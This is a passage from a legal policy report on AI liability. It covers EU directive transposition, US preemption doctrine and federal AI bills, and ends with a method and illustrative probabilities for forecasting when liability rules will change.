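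Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving it in October 2026. Socialists and Greens want a new liability law, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared careless AI companies to makers of exploding phone chargers. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act is already a full set of rules. Parts of that act are not yet in force, as Stanciuc points out, and it creates no general right to compensation. Only the Commission can propose a new directive. If it did so in 2027 and the process took as long as it did for the 2024 directive, national courts would apply the law from about 2031.

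### Where the member states stand

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to pass national laws implementing the directive. In May 2025, six months after it took effect, only the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland had begun, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that by September 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

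Germany's parliament adopted its law, which covers apps, cloud services and AI systems, on October 8 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). The Swedish bill would apply only from January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). In Austria, the justice ministry's draft had been through public comment, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

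The national laws will also differ, even though the directive mostly forbids states to be stricter or more lenient. Lanphear and colleagues, who advise companies, found that Finland will still not let defendants avoid liability by arguing that science could not have revealed the defect. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect, which may make the presumption easier to get. The directive does not clearly allow that, so the Court of Justice may have to rule. In the meantime, victims who have a choice will sue where the test is easier.

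The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, so claims over older software will stay under the old law for years. In a member state that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't sue a company under the directive itself. She can ask national courts to interpret existing law in line with it, as French courts did with an earlier directive in the 1990s while their parliament delayed.

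## Federal preemption of state AI law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law. Congress can therefore set one AI liability rule for every state, as the European directive does for member states, or remove the states' rules without replacing them. By early December 2026 it had done neither, though its members had been proposing ways to do so since May 2025. Most of the proposals would let the woman whose chatbot tripled her painkiller dose continue her suit, but changing a few words in them could end it.

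### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption takes three forms. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute lists the state laws it overrides. Conflict preemption occurs when a company can't obey both state and federal law, or when state law would obstruct what Congress set out to achieve. Field preemption occurs when federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude Congress meant to exclude state law.

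Few preemption clauses mention tort suits, so courts often have to decide whether a damages award counts as the kind of state law the clause forbids. A company that expects to pay repeated awards will change its product, even though no award orders it to. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a suit over a smoker's death from lung cancer, the Supreme Court interpreted two versions of the federal cigarette law. The 1965 version stopped states from requiring a "statement" about smoking and health in advertisements, and the justices held that it covered only rules made by legislatures and agencies. In 1969 Congress barred any state "requirement or prohibition" on the subject, and six of the nine justices thought those words covered damages suits too. The family could therefore no longer argue that advertisements under the 1969 wording needed stronger warnings, though it could still sue for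 fraud.

Such suits have survived under other wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued after his wife fell from a motorboat and was killed by a propeller, arguing that the engine should have had a propeller guard. Federal law barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that set a different safety standard for boats. The Court unanimously let him sue, partly because the word "regulation" would add nothing if "law" already included judge-made law. The AI moratorium of 2025 used almost the same phrase.

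Field preemption doesn't always end tort suits either. Bullock notes that courts have read the Atomic Energy Act to override state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants, but to leave many other state laws on the plants in force. Karen Silkwood's estate won $10 million in punitive damages after plutonium from a fuel plant contaminated her. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out such an award, because Congress had assumed that victims could still sue. But in *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products* (2012), the Court rejected claims over a railway worker's exposure to asbestos in locomotive brakes, because a 1911 statute had left the design of locomotives entirely to federal regulators. None of the AI bills so far would regulate chatbots that thoroughly, so whether the woman's suit survives depends on express and conflict preemption.

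### Lessons from devices, drugs and pesticides

The effect of the 1976 clause on medical devices depends on the meaning of the word "requirement", as it did with the cigarette law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a woman sue over a failed pacemaker that regulators had cleared because it resembled older models. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred a suit over a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had examined that catheter's design in detail. The agency spent about 20 hours on average clearing a device based on its similarity to an older one, compared with about 1,200 on a full approval. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a developer would have a strong defence if its model had passed a detailed federal review, but a weak one if it had only filed a safety plan with an agency.

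The drug statute has no such clause for prescription drugs, so their makers argue instead that state-law claims conflict with federal law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court upheld an award to Diana Levine, who lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a method that the label warned about but did not forbid. It ruled for her because the maker could have strengthened the label without waiting for the FDA. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), it ruled against patients who had taken generic drugs, because a generic maker must copy the brand's label and could not have changed it alone. *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) made the defence harder for brand makers. A company that blames the FDA for a missing warning must show that it gave the agency full information and that the agency told it that it would not approve the warning.

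AI companies can change a chatbot overnight, so the woman's position is close to Levine's. It would be closer to the generic drug patients' position if a federal agency had to approve every new version before release.

The federal pesticide statute bars state labelling "requirements" that add to the federal ones or differ from them. Texas peanut farmers sued Dow, claiming that its weedkiller had stunted their crops. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a state may award damages for breach of a duty that matches the federal one, and that the clause doesn't bar claims over a pesticide's design or testing. In January 2026 the Court agreed to decide, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, whether the statute bars a failure-to-warn claim over the weedkiller Roundup. A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell $1.25 million because Monsanto didn't warn of cancer, and the company argued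 that federal regulators had approved the label without such a warning. An AI developer could try the same argument if an agency reviewed its warnings and didn't ask for more.

### Three clauses applied to the wrong dose

The table compares three preemption clauses that Congress could have passed before the woman took the pills. It shows how each would affect her claims and claims under state chatbot laws such as California's SB 243.

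| Federal clause | Negligence and products claims | Right to sue under a chatbot law |
|---|---|---|
| Bars state laws aimed at AI development | Probably survive | Probably survives |
| Bars any state law "relating to" AI | Could end | Ends |
| Bars state AI laws but saves common-law claims | Survive unless they conflict with a federal rule | Ends |

**Laws aimed at AI development.** Negligence and products liability apply to ladders and cars as well as chatbots, so they don't single out AI. The company could answer that a verdict based on its training methods regulates development in practice, as a majority of the justices reasoned about advertising in *Cipollone*. The plaintiff's lawyers could avoid most of that risk by focusing on the missing check against a drug database, which the company could have added after training. New law would be more exposed to preemption. If a state supreme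 court declared the training of advanced AI an abnormally dangerous activity, developers could argue with some force that the court had made a rule about AI development.

**Any law "relating to" AI.** The Supreme Court has read "relating to" to cover any state law with a connection to the subject. When an insurer kept stopping Everett Dedeaux's disability payments, he sued under Mississippi's general tort law. In *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux* (1987), the Court unanimously held that federal law barred his claim because it related to an employee benefit plan. Dedeaux could still sue for the benefits under federal law, but the woman would have no remedy at all. Her lawyers would argue that Congress would not have left her without one unless it said so, a point the Court accepted in Silkwood's case. Judges have mostly let injured passengers sue airlines despite a clause preempting state laws "related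 to" airline services, partly because the same statute requires airlines to insure against injuries.

A drafter who wanted to end the plaintiff's suit would also be careful in naming what the clause preempts. A clause that preempts any "law or regulation" would help her suit survive, as it helped Sprietsma's. The airline statute also preempts any "other provision having the force and effect of law", and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that this includes common law.

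A savings clause that preserves common-law claims would best protect a woman suing a chatbot maker over a dosage answer, but the maker could still argue that her claim conflicts with federal policy. The car safety statute had such a clause, which provided that obeying federal standards exempted nobody from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still barred, by five votes to four, a claim by Alexis Geier, who had driven a Honda with no driver's airbag into a tree in 1992. Regulators had wanted a mixture of airbags and other restraints on the road, and a duty to install airbags would have frustrated that plan. In 2011, however, the Court let a family sue Mazda over a seat that had only a lap belt, since regulators had permitted such belts mainly because the safer kind cost more. If a federal rule let chatbot makers either refuse dosage questions or answer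 them from the drug's label, the woman's claim would be at risk only if regulators had specifically wanted both kinds of chatbot on the market.

The other gap is in the words "common law". Washington and New Jersey, among other states, have put their products liability rules into statutes, so a company could argue that a products claim there is not a common-law claim. Bowen Wan's parents might face that argument if Washington law governs their suit. A clause that saved claims under "common law or statute" would protect their claim, but it would also save many of the state AI laws that the rest of the federal statute is meant to override.

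### The federal proposals, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. According to Bullock, it would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation" that regulated AI models or systems, with a few exceptions, including one for "generally applicable" laws. The woman's suit would probably have survived under that exception and the reasoning in *Sprietsma*. California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, and the companion chatbot laws would have been at risk because they single out AI.

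Senators shortened the moratorium to five years and tied it to new federal money for broadband. A late version would have spared general laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a company facing a large verdict might have claimed such a burden. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. That November, Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill but failed.

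Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would widen liability, whereas the moratorium would have cut back state law. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, it would classify AI systems as products. That would answer the question that the California Supreme Court may not reach until about 2033. A person could sue a developer for defective design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue, generally within four years, according to National Law Review. A company that deployed another's model could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent, so a pharmacy chain might be dropped from the woman's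 suit while the developer stayed in it.

The design standard is stricter than it may appear. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the text to a model act by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that usually favours limits on lawsuits. A plaintiff could win by proposing a reasonable alternative design or by showing that the original design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill doesn't define.

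The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could protect people more strongly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that the act would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even over earlier harm. That would be an unusual benefit to people who have already been harmed, though National Law Review warns that it could raise fairness and constitutional due process concerns.

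**The White House framework.** On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It would have kept general state laws against fraud and harm to consumers, but stopped states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. That restriction would not affect the woman, who broke no law, but it might well affect the suits over the shooting at Florida State University, depending on whether Congress treated damages as a penalty.

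In the same week, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI laws but let states enact more protective ones, and the law firm thought the draft's savings clause might leave much of state consumer protection law in force. Plaintiffs' lawyers would have welcomed this draft and opposed the other text, although both came from the same party and carried similar slogans.

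Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Its main clause would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State laws on the use or deployment of models would have stayed in force. An explanatory document from Trahan's office listed laws the draft would preempt, including California's training data disclosure law and the California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the largest models. Developers would have had to publish plans against disasters that might kill or injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

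That list contains no tort rules, so the draft resembles the development clause tested above. Safety groups still opposed it, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported within a week that a leading House Democrat had undercut it.

The same two members then produced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Savings clauses would preserve generally applicable law, rules for deployers and users, and protections for minors. A strict liability statute like Rhode Island's would probably not be preempted, since it concerns none of these areas. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI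 Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

**The Senate draft of September 2026.** Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a bill whose text they have not published. According to Reuters reporting relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe.

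That combination needs the most care. Without the text, people outside the talks can't tell whether an injured person could sue for breach of the duty, or whether "state AI laws" would include tort claims. If the bill borrowed the word "requirement" from the device statute, a developer could argue that federal law barred state tort claims over a model the government had examined and allowed to be released, just as it barred claims over the catheter in *Riegel*. A savings clause would help plaintiffs more here than in a bill that only required companies to publish plans.

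In October and November 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other people's systems, members of Congress drafted liability rules for agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps. Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make operators and developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills, a test close to negligence.

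Trahan went further on October 7 with a discussion draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft is therefore the nearest federal counterpart to the Rhode Island bill. The woman could not use it because she asked the chatbot herself and so is not a third party. Her sister, who fell ill after taking the dose second-hand, would have to show that a chatbot answering a question was acting as an agent.

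On November 19, after the elections, Trahan published a new explanation of the FRONTIER Act in which she called for "floor preemption", meaning the act would override only state laws that are less protective than it is. Courts would then have to decide which state laws are more protective. That is easy if a state requires an audit every year instead of every two, but hard if it requires a different kind of audit.

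### What the president can do without Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funding. An executive order directs the work of the federal government and cannot cancel a state statute, as Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, pointed out within days of the signing.

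Without a federal AI statute, the federal government can still sue a state, but it has to rely on other legal grounds. It can claim that a state law violates the First Amendment, treats people unequally, or burdens trade between states. The Supreme Court made the trade argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

Colorado is the main test so far. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI act, and the Justice Department joined, arguing that the act would in effect make companies take account of race and sex. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes this as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law. The court paused enforcement, and Colorado replaced the act in May before any judge had ruled on the argument. The suit was part of the reason, but the governor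 had wanted changes since the day he signed the act, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 in July 2026 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. *Wyeth v. Levine* suggests that a court would give the statement little weight. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to defer to the FDA's 2006 declaration that its approval of a label overrode state tort claims, because Congress had not given the agency that power and the agency had reversed its position without consulting the states.

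None of these tools applies to the woman's suit. The task force challenges statutes, but her claim rests on a state's general tort law. The department could at most file a brief supporting the company's free speech defence.

The administration has come to rely on liability suits. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI is safest when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, also prefers existing liability law to new rules. Existing liability law is almost all state tort law, so officials can't easily hold this view and also ask Congress to override state law.

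Lawyers doubt that existing law adequately covers harm by AI agents. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle who pays for such harm or how careful an agent's maker must be. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acted without instructions.

### One national rule or fifty

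The best argument for a national rule is that a developer trains one model and releases it everywhere, so the strictest large state can in practice set the rule for the others, whose voters had no say. Ball argued in the findings of a model statute that a patchwork of state rules on design, training and release splits up safety work and hurts startups in particular. Bullock opposes most of the preemption proposals but agrees that the federal government would ideally do most of the regulating of frontier AI development.

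Ball's statute expressly preserves the common law, along with consumer protection, contract and criminal law. He objects to rules that tell a developer what to do before it releases a model. A damages award doesn't prescribe a method, and juries in different states have judged the same cars and drugs for decades.

Some arguments for preemption do apply to tort law. Justice Scalia wrote in *Riegel* that a jury sees how a dangerous design harmed one patient but doesn't hear from the patients it helped. LawAI, a legal research institute, told a group of senators that Congress has reason to act because courts can rule only on the cases before them and may respond slowly and inconsistently. Both arguments support a better rule, but a clause that only removes state claims doesn't supply one. A national standard would also bring less uniformity than promised, as the Congressional Research Service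 warned during the debate over general products liability bills.

Opponents of preemption point out that nobody can tell in advance which rules a technology will need. Bullock imagines a moratorium on state electricity law a few years after the first homes had power, which would have left Washington to license electricians and decide where to bury power lines. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that preemption would turn the present floor into "a federal ceiling" while Congress has stalled on technology for twenty years. The Court noted in *Levine* that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs on the market, and that lawsuits uncovered dangers it had missed. AI agencies are newer and smaller than the FDA.

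Bullock argues that Congress should override state laws only on the subjects its own law covers. A federal rule on safety plans and audits, for example, should displace only state rules on safety plans and audits. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. Bullock claimed in November 2025 that state laws put no significant burden on developers, but that was before Illinois required outside audits and a dozen states regulated companion chatbots. Companies now have a stronger case for uniform rules on audits than they did then.

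### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027. All the bills described above lapse when the old Congress ends on January 3, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Until then, Republican leaders could still attach preemption to a year-end spending bill, but Democrats have little reason to agree in December when they could get better terms in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays Reuters, reports that Democrats are preparing bills on independent testing of advanced systems, consumer protections and company liability.

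In 2025, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to end debate on a preemption bill. Democrats will now need Republican votes to reach the required 60, as well as President Trump's signature. To become law, a bill has to offer the president some uniformity and Democrats a savings clause that preserves some state laws.

A bill on the largest models is the most likely to meet those terms, because its sponsors come from both parties and companies would gain from one set of audit rules. But the parties disagree about whether states should be allowed to set stricter rules than the federal one, and Congress has often spent years on smaller disagreements. Such a law has perhaps a one-in-four chance of passing before the 2028 elections. It would almost certainly not affect ordinary injury suits.

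A general federal claim like the one in the AI LEAD Act is much less likely, with perhaps a one in twenty chance. Trial lawyers and technology companies would fight over it as trial lawyers and manufacturers did over products liability, and Republican senators could block it with 41 votes. A narrow law on hacking by AI agents has better odds, especially after another serious breach. Hawley's bill has a sponsor from each party, and Congress passed an oil spill liability law 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, following a decade of deadlock.

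A federal statute that expressly barred people from suing AI companies is the least likely outcome. It would need the votes of Democrats who campaigned on holding those companies responsible, and it would contradict the administration's own reliance on lawsuits. The greater danger to these claims is a broad preemption clause, with a phrase such as "relating to", in a long bill about something else. A court might not decide what the phrase meant until years after Congress passed the bill.

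## Estimating how long a particular change will take

The table collects the figures for each route, mostly from efforts that succeeded.

| Route | Time to first binding rule | Time to majority adoption | Reach | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State courts | About 7 years for one suit that reaches a state's highest court; 19 for strict products liability, counted from *Escola* | About 7 years for strict products liability | One state per ruling | Moderate: a legislature can override a ruling within a session or two |
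| Restatement or Principles | None alone; 5 to 11 years to a finished text | Depends on the courts, which it speeds up | States whose courts adopt it | Easy: Ohio rejected one within weeks |
| Uniform act | 4 to 6 years at the usual pace | 2 to 10 years for the successes; never for the two tort acts | States that enact it | Moderate: each legislature can amend or repeal it |
| State statute | 3 to 9 months to signature, about a year to taking effect | 3 to 4 years at best, often never | One state | Easy: the next session can postpone or repeal it |
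| Congress | 3 years at the median, from 11 days to 8 years | Zero | The whole country | Hard: repeal usually needs 60 Senate votes |

### The procedure

An estimate starts with a description of the change precise enough that two people would later agree on whether it had happened. It should name the rule, the claims it covers, and the states that must have it, and say whether it has to be in force or only signed. "Chatbot companies become liable for harm" is too vague, because they can already lose negligence suits. Bills to override state AI laws often exempt "generally applicable" laws, but the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* reports that experts barely agree on what the phrase means. A forecast of such a bill's effect on lawsuits therefore depends on how judges will interpret it.

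The next step is to list the routes that could produce the rule and, for each one, add up the usual length of the stages still ahead. The total will tend to be too short, because a stage that usually takes one year can finish three years late but at most one year early.

The forecaster then estimates the chance of getting through each stage, assuming the effort has got through the earlier ones, and multiplies these chances together. A bill with a 50 per cent chance in committee, 70 per cent in each chamber and 85 per cent with the governor has about a 21 per cent chance of becoming law. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by the consumer group Public Citizen, listed 88 state bills in June 2026. Of the 66 that had clearly passed or failed, 13 had become law, or about 20 per cent, which is close to the figure in the example. Another 51 had failed, and governors had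 vetoed two.

When two routes could each produce the rule, the chance that at least one succeeds is 100 per cent minus the chance that both fail. Suppose the courts have a 20 per cent chance, the legislature has a 10 per cent chance, and neither affects the other. The chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 28 per cent, slightly less than the 30 per cent from adding the two. Routes usually do affect one another, so the last step is to adjust for that.

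### How one route triggers or blocks another

A court ruling can provoke a legislature to overturn it. In *Vesely v. Sager* (1971), the California Supreme Court let an injured driver sue a bar owner who had kept serving a plainly drunk customer. In 1978 the court extended the rule to private hosts, and the legislature abolished most such claims the same year. The 1971 ruling had mainly threatened businesses that sold alcohol and lasted seven years, while the 1978 ruling exposed anyone who gave a party to lawsuits and lasted months. A ruling that all software is a product would similarly draw more opposition than one about chatbots, so it would be less likely to survive.

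Courts sometimes limit the effect of a statute meant to overturn their decisions. In 1974 Washington's Supreme Court held two eye doctors negligent for not giving a simple glaucoma test, although their profession didn't require it for patients of that age. The legislature passed a statute the next year to restore the professional standard, but in 1979 the court read the statute narrowly enough to keep its own rule.

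Legislatures sometimes narrow a court ruling without overturning it. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. In 1985, California limited this duty by statute to serious threats of violence against reasonably identifiable victims, and many other states passed similar laws. If a court held that chatbot companies must act on users' threats, legislators could limit that duty in the same way.

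State laws also prompt federal bills, though Congress doesn't always pass them. Food companies needed a federal law by July 1, 2016, when Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food, and Congress replaced Vermont's law with a national rule that month. But after most states passed data breach laws, members of Congress introduced bills for a national standard for two decades without enacting one. AI companies face a deadline like the food companies' on January 1, 2027, when laws on the largest models take effect in New York and Illinois, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*.

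A lawsuit can lead to a statute long before it leads to a ruling. Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026. Adam Raine's mother attended an event for California's new child safety laws that day, according to the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Her family's suit against OpenAI had not yet produced a ruling on the product question. A forecaster who followed only the court case would have missed the first legal change it helped bring about.

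### Faster or slower than the 1960s

Some legal changes now move faster than they did after *Greenman* because advocates write model bills and offer them to legislators in many states at once. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* describes one, backed by the Consumer Federation of America, that focuses on targeted advertising and the sale of personal data. When the article was published, lawmakers had introduced the bill in Arizona and Vermont, and its backers were talking to legislators in eight other states.

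States have introduced bills quickly but have not passed them as fast. Public Citizen labels six bills as taking a "data privacy approach", which seems to match this model. Those in Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont failed, and Arizona's had not passed by June 2026.

Courts will probably move more slowly than they did in the 1960s. The defendants then ranged from bottlers to toolmakers, and no company was sued often enough to plan which cases to appeal. The handful of companies that make the leading chatbots can plan their appeals. If different uses of AI need different rules, as Abraham and Sharkey expect, judges will also have no short section to copy. AI tools that make legal drafting cheaper might bring more suits, but they would not make a supreme court decide them sooner.

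### Most states' highest courts hold that a chatbot is a product

All the numbers in this example and the next two are illustrations, and readers can replace any they disagree with and recalculate. The change in this example is complete once the highest courts of at least 26 states have held that a general-purpose chatbot is a product for strict liability claims. Five states never adopted strict liability in tort, which leaves 45. If four in five courts that decide the question say yes, 33 of the 45 must decide it to produce 26 such holdings. If only two in three say yes, 39 must decide it.

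If California's court rules first, in about 2033, and two more states adopt the rule each year, the twenty-sixth state would adopt it in late 2045. It would do so in 2039 if four states adopted the rule each year, as happened after *Greenman*, and in 2058 if only one did.

| Stage | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| At least one state's highest court decides the question by 2036 | 80% |
| The early rulings say a chatbot is a product | 60% |
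| At least 33 of the 45 courts decide it by 2050 | 25% |
| No statute or federal rule takes the question away from the courts | 80% |
| All four | About 10% |

The 60 per cent is a compromise between conflicting evidence. Judge Conway let the products liability claims in *Garcia* go ahead, but Berbari and Laws list older decisions that went the other way. In 2000 a federal court in Kentucky refused to treat video games as products, and in 2022 one in California held that Airbnb's app was a service. Google made a newer argument in May 2026, in a father's suit over his son's suicide. According to Mealey's in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), Google said that products liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs.

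The third stage matters most. An American Law Institute text that judges could cite might double the chance of passing that stage to 50 per cent, which would raise the total to about 19 per cent. Changing the question raises the estimate more. On the same numbers, there is a roughly 48 per cent chance that at least one state's highest court will say by 2036 that a chatbot is a product.

### Ten states let the families of harmed minors sue

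Ten states have passed statutes that let a child harmed by a companion chatbot, or the child's family, sue the operator for damages. On a strict count, four have: California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington.

A lenient count could reach eight states. According to Orrick, Colorado, Connecticut and Hawaii treat a breach of their chatbot laws as an unfair trade practice. Consumers can often sue over such practices, unless the chatbot law rules that out. Tennessee would be the eighth, because Engine says SB 1493 includes a right to sue and Public Citizen lists it as enacted.

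Suppose 15 states consider a suitable bill each year and each has a 15 per cent chance of passing one. That would add just over two states a year on average, close to the recent pace. The table shows the chance of reaching ten states, starting from the strict count of four, if the states decide independently.

| Chance per state each year | Ten states by the end of 2028 | Ten states by the end of 2029 |
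|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29% |
| 15% | 29% | 69% |
| 25% | 80% | 98% |

Because states copy one another, their decisions are not really independent, and adoptions would tend to bunch. This makes both very early and very late dates more likely than the table shows. On the lenient count, only two more states are needed, and at 15 per cent the chance of getting them in the 2027 sessions alone is 68 per cent.

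A federal law is unlikely to block this change. The president's order against state AI laws exempts child safety, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve protections for minors. A 5 per cent chance that Congress blocks it anyway lowers the middle estimate for 2029 from 69 to about 66 per cent. Companies would have to obey the tenth law somewhat later, since most chatbot laws take effect months after the governor signs them.

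A right to sue is worth using only if the possible award is large enough. Washington lets a judge triple a family's damages, but only up to $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. A forecaster who cares about compensation should therefore include a minimum award in the definition of the change being forecast.

### Congress bars state tort claims against model developers

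Congress could do this in at least three ways. It could explicitly abolish the claims, pass a vague clause in a larger AI bill that the Supreme Court later reads as abolishing them, or replace lawsuits with a compensation scheme, as it partly did for vaccines. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, by the law professor Kyle Logue, proposes a federal compensation scheme for physical injuries. Manufacturers and deployers would pay fixed benefits regardless of fault, and injured people could not sue under state tort law over covered injuries.

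| Path, in one two-year Congress | Illustrative stages | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Open bar | 10% reaches a floor vote × 30% House passes it × 20% Senate passes it × 80% president signs | 0.5% |
| Vague clause | 25% larger bill passes × 10% clause is broad and saves no tort claims × 40% Supreme Court reads it as a bar | 1% |
| Compensation scheme | 10% crisis over insurance or supply × 5% Congress agrees on a scheme | 0.5% |

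The three paths rarely overlap, so adding their probabilities gives a close enough estimate, about 2 per cent per Congress. If the odds stayed the same for five Congresses, the chance over ten years would be about 10 per cent.

The result depends heavily on whether the bill includes a savings clause. If the chance that a larger bill contains a broad preemption clause without a savings clause rose from 10 to 40 per cent, the total for each Congress would rise to about 5 per cent and the ten-year figure to about 23 per cent. People who want to keep tort claims therefore gain more from watching the wording of long AI bills than from opposing bills that would openly abolish lawsuits.

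A change made through the second path also has no clear date. The Supreme Court ruled 23 years after the statute for cigarettes and 32 years after it for medical devices. A forecaster needs to decide in advance whether to date the change from the statute or the ruling.

Wyoming already has a narrower rule, in effect since July 2026, that protects developers from damages when someone else uses their AI system to commit a crime or cause harm. It does not cover systems that the developer knew or intended would mainly serve illegal purposes, according to Orrick. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a similar limit on state penalties. A national bar limited to misuse by others would attract more votes than a general one, so it needs its own time estimate.

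### Published forecasts

Forecasters have estimated the chances of a federal AI law, but there seem to be no forecasts of when state courts will decide the product question. In November 2025, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave a 38 per cent chance of a law overriding state AI regulation. The market, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, counted even a law that overrode only some kinds of AI rules or penalised states for having them. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no such law.

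Another market, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, was on whether the federal government would impose a new AI safety requirement on private companies in 2026, by statute or executive order. Its price fell from 37 per cent in January to 26 per cent in May. Neither market attracted much betting.

Neither market was about lawsuits. A statute that replaced state audit rules would resolve the first market as a yes without changing any tort claim, so that market's price can't serve as an estimate for the third example.

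State of AI's *Federal vs State AI Regulation* reviews a forecast that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. His December 2025 order set up lawsuits against state laws but did not ban them directly, so whether the first part came true depends on what counts as a ban. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the order.

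### Common errors

Counting bills makes change look closer than it is. Hanson (2026), in *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws*, reported that 25 states were considering laws to expose chatbot companies to civil suits, while only three had enacted protections. One state can also account for several bills. Public Citizen's tracker listed five in Missouri, all of which failed. The 13 enacted laws it listed came from 11 of its 33 states, so a state was more likely to enact a law than a single bill was to pass. Trackers also miss some laws, and this one omits New Hampshire's.

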